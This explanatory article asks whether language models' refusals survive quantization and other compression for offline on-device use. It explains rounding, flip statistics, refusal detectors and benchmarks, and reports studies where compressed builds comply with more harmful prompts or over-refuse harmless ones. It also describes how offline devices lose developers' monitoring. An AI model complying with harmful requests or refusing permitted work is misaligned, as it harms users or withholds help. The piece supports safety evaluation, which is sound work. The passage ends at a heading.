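# Safety properties that fail when AI models are compressed and run offline

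## What changes when a model is compressed and moved onto a device?

A large language model's weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training, determine what it writes. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 8 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 16 GB, more memory than most phones have. People therefore usually run a compressed copy on edge devices (hardware near the user, such as a phone, laptop, vehicle or robot). To make one, they store each weight in fewer bits, remove some of the weights, or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

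Most safety work happens before a model is compressed and moved onto a device. The developer trains the 16-bit model to decline certain requests, tests it, and runs it in its own data centre with filters, logs and staff as safeguards. The copy on the device has different weights and may have none of those safeguards. The questions are therefore whether the copy still behaves as safely as the model the developer tested, and what happens to oversight when the developer can't see the copy running. Here, "the original" means the full-precision model, which has 16 bits per weight, and a "build" means a compressed copy of it made with a particular method, setting and tool. A popular original has dozens of builds that do not all behave alike.

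### Where refusal comes from

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which gives it language and most of its knowledge, including knowledge the developer doesn't want it to share. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers. Refusal, meaning that the model declines a request it was trained to decline, comes mostly from post-training.

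The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with the answers it wants and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Some of the pairs consist of a harmful prompt and a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on excessive refusal, cites earlier work in which making about 5% of the examples refusals was often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers usually go further and train on human preferences. *RISA* (2026) describes how OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern. People ranked the model's answers, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning, which also works by changing the weights, pushed the first model towards answers that scored well.

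In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught the pre-trained version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, using several methods. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 65.5% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised. Fine-tuning on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts reduced this to 34.3%, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers reduced it to 1.2%. Both methods also increased over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 6.0% to 59.6% with the first method and to 34.4% with the second. The boundary between refusing and answering is therefore learned, and it is not very precise even before compression.

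A model's refusals depend on the same weights that do its other work, and compression alters nearly all of those weights. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) worked with pairs of models that had the same architecture, one with safety training and one without. From each of three test sets, they picked 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. When they copied only the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, from the safety-trained model into the other, the second model in one pair refused 27, 19 and 17 of the 30 prompts. It also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts. In the other pair, the second model refused 21, 17 and 4 of the 30 harmful prompts.

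### Rounding, worked through

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits by rounding each one to the nearest of a few allowed values. For example, a group of neighbouring weights might range from -0.60 to 0.90. Four bits can represent 16 values, so a quantization tool spaces 16 levels evenly across that range, 0.10 apart. A weight of 0.23 then becomes 0.20.

The file does not contain the number 0.20. It contains the code 8, because 0.20 is level 8 when the lowest level is number 0, and it contains two further numbers for the whole group: the gap *s* = 0.10 and the lowest value *m* = -0.60. In general, for a weight *w*,

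code = round((*w* − *m*) / *s*), and restored weight = *s* × code + *m*.

With the numbers above, (0.23 + 0.60) / 0.10 is 8.3, which rounds to 8, and 0.10 × 8 − 0.60 gives back 0.20. This is the scheme that Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, describes for a simple 4-bit format called Q4_1. The same group at other precisions looks like this:

| Bits | Levels | Gap between levels | 0.23 becomes | Largest possible error |
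|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | about 0.006 | 0.229 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Each additional bit roughly halves the gap and, on the usual approximation that Kurt gives, cuts the average squared error to about a quarter.

The range of the group matters as much as the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight were 3.00 instead of 0.90. The 15 gaps would then have to cover 3.60, each would be 0.24 wide, and 0.23 would become 0.12. A single outlier makes the rounding coarser for the whole group, so common formats use groups as small as 32 weights. Small groups take more space, however, because each needs its own *s* and *m*. If those two numbers take 16 bits each, a group of 32 weights needs 128 bits for the codes and 32 more for the pair, so the "4-bit" format uses 5 bits for each weight. The accurate measure is bits per weight, which is the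 average storage for each weight, including the scale factors stored with it.

Three billion weights take 6 GB at 16 bits each (3 billion × 16 / 8 bytes) and about 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits each. Real files are a little larger. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists SmolLM3-3B, a model of about that size, at 1.92 GB in a popular 4-bit setting and 3.28 GB in an 8-bit one. The 4-bit setting uses more bits for the parts of the model that rounding damages most, such as the table that turns words into numbers. The device also needs working memory for the conversation.

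Compressing a model to 4 bits barely lowers its scores on the usual tests. Kurt made 13 builds of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran each on the same five benchmarks. The original averaged 69.5 points, and a 4-bit build 69% smaller averaged 69.2. The most heavily compressed 3-bit build averaged 65.5, and its score in school mathematics dropped from 77.6 to 68.3. Results like these explain why 4 bits has become the default. But the five benchmarks cover mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness, not refusal.

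### Methods and formats

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Anyone with the weights and a free tool can do it. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the model can adjust its other weights to compensate. This requires a training set-up and suitable data, and in practice the developer does it. Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, a June 2026 announcement about its open Gemma 4 family, reports better quality with quantization-aware training than with post-training quantization. It also describes a format for phones that uses as few as 2 bits in some layers and higher precision in others.

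Four names recur in the experiments on compressed models:

- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time. After each column it adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded, so that they cancel part of the error.
- AWQ looks for the weights that get multiplied by large internal signals, since errors there do most damage, and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less.
- GGUF is a file format, the one used by llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models on ordinary computers. It can hold many kinds of rounding. In the setting Q4_K_M, the "4" gives the nominal bits, "K" stands for a scheme that nests small groups inside blocks of 256 weights, and "M" marks the medium one of several mixtures of precision.
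- MXFP4 is a 4-bit format that recent chips can process directly. Its levels are tiny floating-point numbers, closely spaced near zero and further apart away from it. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models use it, and the larger one, with roughly 120 billion weights, fits in 63 GB.

GPTQ and AWQ need calibration data, which is sample text that the tool runs through the model to see which weights matter. Calibration is optional for GGUF files, where the resulting statistics are called an importance matrix. It can determine whether a build works at all. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, quantized the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with and without an importance matrix, changing nothing else. At three low-bit settings, the builds without the matrix solved none of 164 programming tasks, while the calibrated builds solved between 76 and 113. A description such as "a 3-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B"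 is therefore incomplete unless it also says whether the build was calibrated.

During calibration, GPTQ minimises the error in each layer's output on the sample text, and AWQ protects whatever that text activates strongly. Neither has a term for refusal, so refusals get special protection only if the sample text contains some, and often it doesn't. Patodiya calibrated on Wikipedia articles or Python code, and *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of small and compressed models, used Wikipedia text for all its builds. Refusal may well survive along with everything else, but the procedure includes no test of whether it does.

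### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, and sparsity is the share removed. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero wherever they are, a pattern that ordinary hardware can barely exploit. A stricter pattern called 2:4 sets at least two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, and NVIDIA's chips can skip those zeros. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or layers, which makes the model itself smaller, but Lin and colleagues note that quality drops markedly unless the model is retrained.

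Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student has its own weights, so unlike a quantized build, it is not a copy of the original model. It learns the teacher's refusals only to the extent that training elicits them.

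Most copies that people download are quantized, because quantization shrinks a model with relatively little loss of accuracy. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) cite a comparison across six models of 0.5 to 3.8 billion weights, in which 4-bit quantization reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while pruning three quarters of the weights reduced it by up to 48%.

### Which models run on devices, and who makes the builds

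On phones, the maker of the operating system generally supplies the build. Apple introduced two on-device models in 2026, both compressed with quantization-aware training. One has 3 billion weights. The other has 20 billion, which are kept in flash storage, and between 1 and 4 billion of them are loaded into working memory depending on the request. App developers can call the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence from their own software. Android's counterpart is Gemini Nano, which was available on more than 140 million devices by April, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Its newest version is derived from Gemma 4 and needs recent hardware. Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026) counted seven supported phones in late August. Google also publishes open builds of Gemma 4, the smallest of which needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits, 2.9 GB at 4 bits and 1.1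 GB in the phone format.

Laptops and desktop computers can hold far more. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs offline on Apple computers with 32 GB of memory. 葉 (2026), in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算*, reports that the model has 26.4 billion weights and takes up about 20 GB, which works out to about 6 bits per weight. Meta's Muse Glimmer is another such model, as Dent (2026) reported in August in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*.

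Developers of open models like these often lose track of the builds. Singh and colleagues counted more than 200,000 GGUF builds on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, fetches a Q4_K_M build by default for the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models they checked. Many of these builds come from third parties. *PRISM* (2026), a study of how models drift under compression, used GGUF files for seven models, and volunteers or other outside publishers had made every set except Qwen's, which came from the developer.

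Publishers record little about how they make such builds. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF collections, from 61 publishers. None recorded the compiler, processor and arithmetic settings that an outsider would need to reproduce the files exactly. The main obstacle is the missing records rather than the files themselves, since Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight files from four collections bit for bit once they had worked out the missing details. Testing is also limited. Patodiya ran all 305 eligible builds from 15 model lines in Ollama's official library and found seven that solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. These builds ran at normal speed without crashing, but the text they produced was useless. Since the library included builds with such obvious failures, it seems unlikely that anyone checked whether they still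 refused harmful requests.

### Two separate ways for safety to fail

A safety stack is everything a developer runs around a model to keep it safe, including classifiers, logs, account controls and updates. If someone asks a chatbot in a data centre for help with a poison, a classifier may block the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, or a second classifier may block the answer. The system logs the exchange, and the user can lose their account after repeated attempts. If a new trick gets through, the developer can change the system for everyone the same day. When the same model runs on a phone in flight mode, its own refusal is the only safeguard unless the app maker has installed a guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or replies and blocks harmful ones. If the model on the phone answers the request, the developer will not find out.

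In this example, the weights could be identical in both places, which is why it helps to separate two kinds of failure. Compression can change the weights that produce refusal, or the model can stay the same but lose the protections around it. These failures often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Apple compresses the models on its servers as well as those on its phones, so a compressed model can still have a good deal of protection around it. A hospital or an army can also run an uncompressed model on a large air-gapped machine, meaning one that is physically or logically cut off from outside networks. Nor is a model on a device always offline. Most phones reconnect within hours and can receive a new version, whereas a machine on an air-gapped network gets one when somebody carries it in.

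Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, similarly separate threats to the model from threats that come from its deployment. They propose the term "security drift" for the difference between the original and compressed versions of a model on some security measure. Their main point is that a small loss on ordinary tasks does not guarantee a small drift. Singh and colleagues found an example outside safety in Granite-4.0-H-1B, a small model from IBM. At full precision, it correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. At about 2.6 bits per weight, it no longer recognised the word, yet still wrote a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe. A user who saw only fluent sentences could miss the damage. Users can also miss lost refusals, since most people never send the prompts that would reveal them.

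Li and colleagues stress that drift can make a model safer or less safe, but their formula takes the absolute difference, which drops the direction. A build that refuses ten percentage points less often than its original therefore has the same drift as one that refuses ten points more often, even though their faults are opposite. The net shift, which is the build's refusal rate minus the original's on the same prompts, keeps the direction.

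The two failures also require different evidence. Running the build and the original on the same prompts reveals a changed model. It cannot reveal a missing safety stack, because the model itself may be as good as before. Each failure also makes the other worse. If a build in a data centre refuses slightly less than its original, the classifiers around it will catch some of the difference. On a disconnected phone without a guard model, the user receives an answer every time rounding causes the model to stop refusing a request.

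## How can one tell whether compression changed a model's refusals?

The basic test is to compare the original model's answers with the compressed model's answers to the same prompts, one prompt at a time. On most prompts, both models refuse or both comply. The useful prompts are the flips, where one model refuses and the other complies. The tester has to count flips from refusal to compliance separately from flips from compliance to refusal.

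In an invented example, a compressed build and the original model are tested on the same 500 harmful prompts. The build complies with 30 that the original refused and refuses 10 that the original answered. That makes 40 flips, a flip rate of 8%. The build also refuses 20 fewer prompts overall, a net shift of −4 percentage points. Another build of the same model also flips on 40 prompts, but 22 change to compliance and 18 to refusal. Its flip rate is still 8%, but its net shift is only −0.8 points.

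The exact McNemar test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If compression changed answers only at random, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin toss. Forty tosses split 30 to 10 or more unevenly about twice in a thousand attempts (p ≈ 0.002), so the first build has very probably become less inclined to refuse. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 18 occurs in 64% of attempts, so the second build shows no detectable shift. It may still have changed, since the same counts would also fit a true fall of about 3 points. To claim that a build is equivalent to its original, a tester has to choose a margin in advance and show that the plausible range for the change lies inside it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, used a margin of 5 points either way.

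The fewer prompts a test uses, the larger a shift must be for the test to detect it. With 500 prompts and 40 flips, the split must reach 27 to 13, a net shift of 2.8 points, for p to fall below 0.05. With 100 prompts and 20 flips, it must reach 15 to 5, a net shift of 10 points. Testing many builds also requires a stricter threshold, because at 0.05 up to one unchanged build in 20 will appear to have shifted.

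Researchers first counted flips to study accuracy. In 2024, Dutta and colleagues showed that a compressed model can score the same as its original even when many individual answers flip from right to wrong or from wrong to right, according to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026). Changes in refusals can also cancel out. In Kaya's 8-bit builds of three small models, the response to between 3% and 10% of prompts flipped between refusing and answering, with no net shift.

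### Flips and "safety erosion" in six models

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the direction of a flip matters. They made 8-bit and 4-bit builds of six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights, and gave every version the same 100 harmful prompts. For each build they report the flip rate and the "safety erosion", which is the rate at which the build answered prompts that the original had refused. Safety erosion therefore excludes flips towards refusal.

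The erosion rate could be a share of all 100 prompts or only of those that the original refused. Every rate they report is a whole percentage, which points to all 100. In that case, subtracting erosion from the flip rate gives the number of prompts that moved towards refusal. (If the rates were shares of the refused prompts only, even fewer prompts would have moved towards compliance, so these counts are if anything too hard on the builds.)

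| 4-bit build | Flips | Towards compliance | Towards refusal | Net shift in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21 | 5 | 16 | +11 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call Phi-3.5-mini the most vulnerable of the six models, yet its 4-bit build refused two more prompts than the original. They describe "severe degradation" in Llama-3.2-1B, whose 4-bit build refused 11 more prompts than the original. Across the six models, 34 answers moved towards compliance and 46 towards refusal. Only Llama-3.2-1B's change has a p-value below 0.05 (about 0.03). That change was towards more refusal, and it would not remain significant after correcting for testing six models.

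The 4-bit results don't support the paper's conclusion that compression "systematically degrades guardrails". They show that many individual answers are unstable, and that the 1-billion-weight Llama is less stable than the 8-billion-weight one, with 21 flips against 6. After compression, Phi-3.5-mini answered ten prompts it had refused before, which matters to anyone worried about those particular requests. But a person looking for harmful answers would have found slightly fewer in the compressed build than in the original.

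### Keywords, judges and people

Those counts also depend on how Li and colleagues recognised a refusal. Their program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, including "sorry", "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". It would therefore count a refusal if a model explained how to pick a lock and added that doing so may be illegal, but count compliance if the model wrote only "I won't help with that". A compressed build that answered as often as the original but dropped such warnings would appear to refuse less often.

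Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, set out when such errors matter. Call the true refusal rate *r*, the share of refusals that the detector catches *s*, and the share of other replies that it wrongly flags *f*. Then

measured rate = *s* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose a detector catches a share *s* of real refusals and wrongly flags a share *f* of other responses. If *s* and *f* are the same for the original and compressed models, the measured change in refusal rate is the true change multiplied by (*s* − *f*). With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a true fall of 10 points is measured as a fall of 7. Any detector that does better than chance then gets the direction right. But if compression changes the wording of refusals, *s* differs between the two models. Suppose both refuse 80% of the prompts, and the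 detector catches 90% of the original's refusals but only 75% of the compressed model's, with no false alarms. The measured refusal rate falls from 72% to 60%, although the true rate is unchanged.

To measure the errors of a typical keyword detector, Abbas and colleagues collected replies from eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Two people labelled 100 of the replies, which were chosen to include ones the detector was likely to get wrong. The detector searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 phrases, and it found only a third of the refusals among the 90 labelled replies to harmful prompts. It missed some because one family of models used a curly apostrophe where the phrase list had a straight one, and others because they came after a long preamble. With both faults fixed, the detector found 80% of the refusals, and 80% of the replies it flagged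 were refusals.

A model judge reads the request and the reply and assigns a label, so it depends less on exact phrases, but accuracy varies widely between judges. WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion weights, found 95% of the refusals and 82% of the harmful answers in the labelled sample. The 1-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3 found 57% of the harmful answers, and just over half of the answers it flagged were not harmful. A consistently strict or lenient judge distorts a comparison less. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found ten cases in which a build's quality scores held up while its refusals fell, and all ten remained when a second judge with a different threshold relabelled the replies.

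Judges also differ in whether they detect refusals or harmful content, and a rambling or evasive reply contains neither. Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to correct the automatic ones across all eight models. With their repaired keyword detector, they measured a refusal rate 4.7 percentage points lower in 4-bit builds than in the originals. About 2.6 of those points were harmful answers, 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 were detector errors. So the fall in refusals was real, but the rise in harmful answers was only a little over half as large as the keyword count suggested. The correction assumes that, for replies of the same kind, the detector errs equally often at each precision, and 100 labelled replies are too few to check that.

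Human labels are the usual standard, though people disagree too. Before they settled their differences, the two annotators had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cutting replies short makes disagreement worse. Kaya made each reply begin with the first eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of a compliant answer and stopped it after 128, so many replies from Qwen2.5-3B ended just as they started to comply. The judge model tended to count a reply as harmful only if it contained the harmful content, whereas Kaya, the only human annotator, also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. The judge labeled 21.1% of the replies harmful and Kaya 38.3%. Both sets of labels showed more harm after 4-bit quantization, but the estimated increase was 6.2 points with the judge's labels and 19.4 with Kaya's, and its size is still very uncertain.

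### Harmful prompts and harmless ones

If a compressed model refuses more harmful prompts than the original did, it may have become better at recognising harm, or it may refuse more of everything. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts, so a test of compression also has to use harmless prompts to measure over-refusal.

Compression can greatly change one model's refusal rate even when the average across models stays nearly the same. Abbas and colleagues gave eight models 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous. The average refusal rate went from 18.6% at 16 bits to 19.1% at 4 bits, but Qwen2.5-0.5B's rate rose by 22.4 points, and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model from the same family, fell by 15.2 points. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes models that both refused more safe prompts and complied with more unsafe ones.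 In that study, the researchers compressed the working memory that a model keeps during a conversation, not its weights.

Five prompt sets appear repeatedly in this research. Two include jailbreaks or disguised requests, which people word to get around a model's refusals.

| Prompt set | What it contains | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 short, direct harmful instructions | Refusal of undisguised requests |
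| HarmBench | Harmful requests from a wider range of categories, with its own judge | Refusal across kinds of harm, including under automated attack |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful questions by category, plus reworded versions of each | Whether refusal depends on the topic or the phrasing |
| WildJailbreak | Harmful requests that use jailbreak tactics found in the wild, and harmless requests in the same style | Resistance to jailbreaks, and over-refusal of prompts that resemble them |
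| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, and 200 unsafe counterparts | Over-refusal |

A prompt set can be too easy or too hard to show a change. At 16 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench, all but one prompt, so its refusals could weaken considerably without changing that score. The smallest models that Abbas and colleagues tested refuse few harmful requests even at full precision, so compression can't reduce their refusals by much. On WildJailbreak, by contrast, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of harmful prompts in Kaya's test, so compression could visibly raise or lower that rate. Two studies of the same model may disagree because only one of them used prompts near the point where the model switches from refusing to answering.

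### How much refusals vary without compression

Chatbots usually choose each word at random, giving more probable words a better chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable word, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities as they are. Li, Abbas and Kaya all ran their main tests at temperature 0 to minimize differences between repeated runs. Many people run models at higher temperatures, where a model can refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, even though its weights haven't changed.

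In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used 876 harmful prompts to test whether four models' refusals changed between repeated runs. The study did not cover compression. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. The 8% in the invented example above looks modest next to the second rate.

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, varied compression and temperature together. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They collected about 2,000 replies from each of 161 configurations, and six models judged the replies. Their main measure was attack success, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer.

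In seven of the nine models Prasad and Pal tested, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16 bits. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the original models, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Higher temperature often left the average success rate almost unchanged but made individual decisions much less stable. Their measure of instability reached 53.0% at temperature 1 in the vulnerable models. Compression and randomness together mostly did less damage than the sum of their separate effects, with an index of compounding that ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports something similar for accuracy, with the same models doing badly at high temperature at every level of quantization.

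Prasad and Pal's results are fairly strong evidence against 4-bit quantization generally removing refusals, because they tested many models and repeated the comparison at several temperatures. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of the number of bits, because a different method was used at each precision. A difference between the 8-bit and 4-bit builds could therefore come from the difference between GPTQ and AWQ. Results from nine models compressed with AWQ also don't establish what happens with GGUF files, which many people download.

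Random sampling also makes flips a poor measure of compression's effect. Kaya ran the original Llama-3.2-3B twice with sampling on, and the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. The original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Most of these flips would have occurred without compression. To measure how a build behaves under sampling, a tester needs to collect several replies to each prompt from both models and compare how often each model refuses. The disagreement between two runs of the original gives the baseline for flips.

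Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation in a model's replies. Programs often process several prompts together in a batch, and tiny differences in the arithmetic can depend on which prompts share it. Abbas and colleagues ran an 8-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B on the 520 AdvBench prompts in two different orders. Only 4% of the replies were identical, and 35 labels changed. The net shift was much more stable, with the build refusing 9.2 percentage points more often than the original in one order and 10.0 points more often in the other. Their 8-bit method rounds the model's internal signals as well as its weights, which was enough to cause the instability. Results from their 4-bit method, which rounds only the weights, hardly depended on the batch.

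Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how often decisions changed for reasons other than quantization in two models that pick an answer from a fixed list. Restarting the server, switching to another program, changing the batch size or using a different low-level routine altered between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. Quantization to 4 bits altered between 3.5% and 5.8%. The effect of 8-bit quantization was harder to distinguish from these other changes. One 8-bit build changed 21 decisions in the smaller model, while restarting the server for that model's 4-bit build changed 20. These were classification tasks, so the percentages may not apply to refusals. But the results are a good reason to run a build and its original in the same program with the same batches, particularly at 8 bits, where rounding may have no more effect than a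 restart.

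## Does a model still refuse after its weights are rounded to four bits?

In most published tests, a 4-bit build of a model refuses harmful requests about as often as the original, within a few percentage points. Some builds refuse far less often, though, and a few refuse more. Two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave very differently, so the model's name and bit count aren't enough to predict how often a build will refuse.

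### The first audits

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited paper, compared compressed models with their originals in eight areas of trustworthiness. It reported that 4-bit models kept their trustworthiness, that 3-bit models lost much of it, and that pruned models did worse than quantized ones. Moderate quantization even improved trustworthiness in some cases, as *Silent Alarm* (2026), a paper on how models recognise danger, notes. These findings made 4 bits look like a safe default.

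In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) later compared more methods at the same number of bits. They started from an existing set of safety questions that they considered too easy and sometimes ambiguous. They asked GPT-4o ten times how likely a model would be to decline each question, dropped those that averaged below 50 out of 100, and checked the rest by hand, which left 1,067 questions. Five linguists then rated the answers of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or broken.

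The linguists rated 90.6% of the original model's answers safe, and 90.8% of those from a 4-bit build made with the QUIK method, so rounding to 4 bits had no visible effect. With a 2-bit build, safe answers fell to 78.8%, while unsafe answers rose from 7.4% to 13.5% and broken ones from 0.7% to 6.3%. For comparison, a full-precision copy of Llama whose refusals had been deliberately removed gave 58.7% safe answers.

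People are too slow and expensive to rate every build, so a model judge that agreed with the linguists 92% of the time rated the others. Its results for two models look like this (share of safe answers, in percent):

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |
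| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |

QUIK rounds most weights much as AWQ does but leaves the most influential ones unrounded. QuIP# and AQLM replace each small group of weights with the closest entry in a shared list of patterns. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. In both models, the 2-bit AQLM build gave more safe answers than the worst 4-bit build, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine which build is safer. According to Kaya, a later version of the study covers 66 quantized variants and again finds no consistently safest method.

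Most of the 4-bit losses in this table are under 6 points, and the largest is 8.6. Kadadekar reported much larger losses in June 2026.

### Builds that look fine and refuse less

People who compress a model often check first whether it still does ordinary tasks well, and test its safety later or not at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar tested whether performance on ordinary tasks is a reliable guide to safety in six models: the 1- and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2, the 1.5- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, and Microsoft's phi-2. Kadadekar used GGUF versions of each at up to seven levels of precision, from 16 bits down to a nominal 2, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. Six of the resulting 51 combinations of model and format serve as baselines for the other 45.

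Each combination was tested on one set of ordinary tasks, such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, and one set of safety prompts. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. Kadadekar classed a build as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Someone who checked only quality would approve such a build.

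Nine builds met this definition, and seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds:

| 4-bit build | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

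The other two were GGUF builds at about 3 and 2 bits. A tenth build, Mistral-7B at 2 bits, fell narrowly outside the definition because its quality dropped by 2.1 points. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and refusals, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

The GGUF builds held up much better. This table gives the largest change in refusal rate, in either direction, that the model judge found for any build in each format:

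| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in judged refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The losses in the first table are all multiples of 1/220, so Kadadekar apparently measured refusals on 220 prompts. The smallest loss, 12.3 points, would then be 27 prompts, which is more than chance would explain unless most of the 220 answers flipped. The 2.7-point loss for Q4_K_M would be six prompts, which chance could easily produce. Kadadekar still declined to call Q4_K_M safe in general, because one of the six builds failed the audit's wider set of checks.

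### Why the quality scores missed the losses

The quality tests contain no harmful requests, so their scores could reveal lost refusals only if rounding always damaged quality and refusals together. A rounded model that has stopped refusing can still summarise an article as well as before, and may answer a harmful request just as fluently.

Kadadekar tested for a link between quality and safety by comparing builds of the same model on 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, builds with better quality also scored better on safety in some models but not in others. Builds with higher BERTScores, for example, refused more often in three models and less often in three others.

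In nearly all 36 pairings, the sign of the correlation between quality and safety differs among the six models. Chance would produce this too, because if quality and safety were unrelated, all six signs would match in only about one pairing in 32. Each sign also rests on fewer than ten builds. The result is evidence that no dependable link exists, but it doesn't show that better quality makes a model less safe. Individual builds are better evidence against using quality to judge safety, since a single build that keeps its quality but loses a fifth of its refusals is a counterexample.

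*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports similar results. It tested AWQ and two simpler kinds of rounding and found that following instructions, refusing harmful requests and going along with deceptive ones deteriorated independently, so measuring one would have revealed little about the others. AWQ seemed to affect instruction-following most, while performance on ordinary user requests fell most with plain 4-bit rounding.

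### A screen based on the wording of refusals

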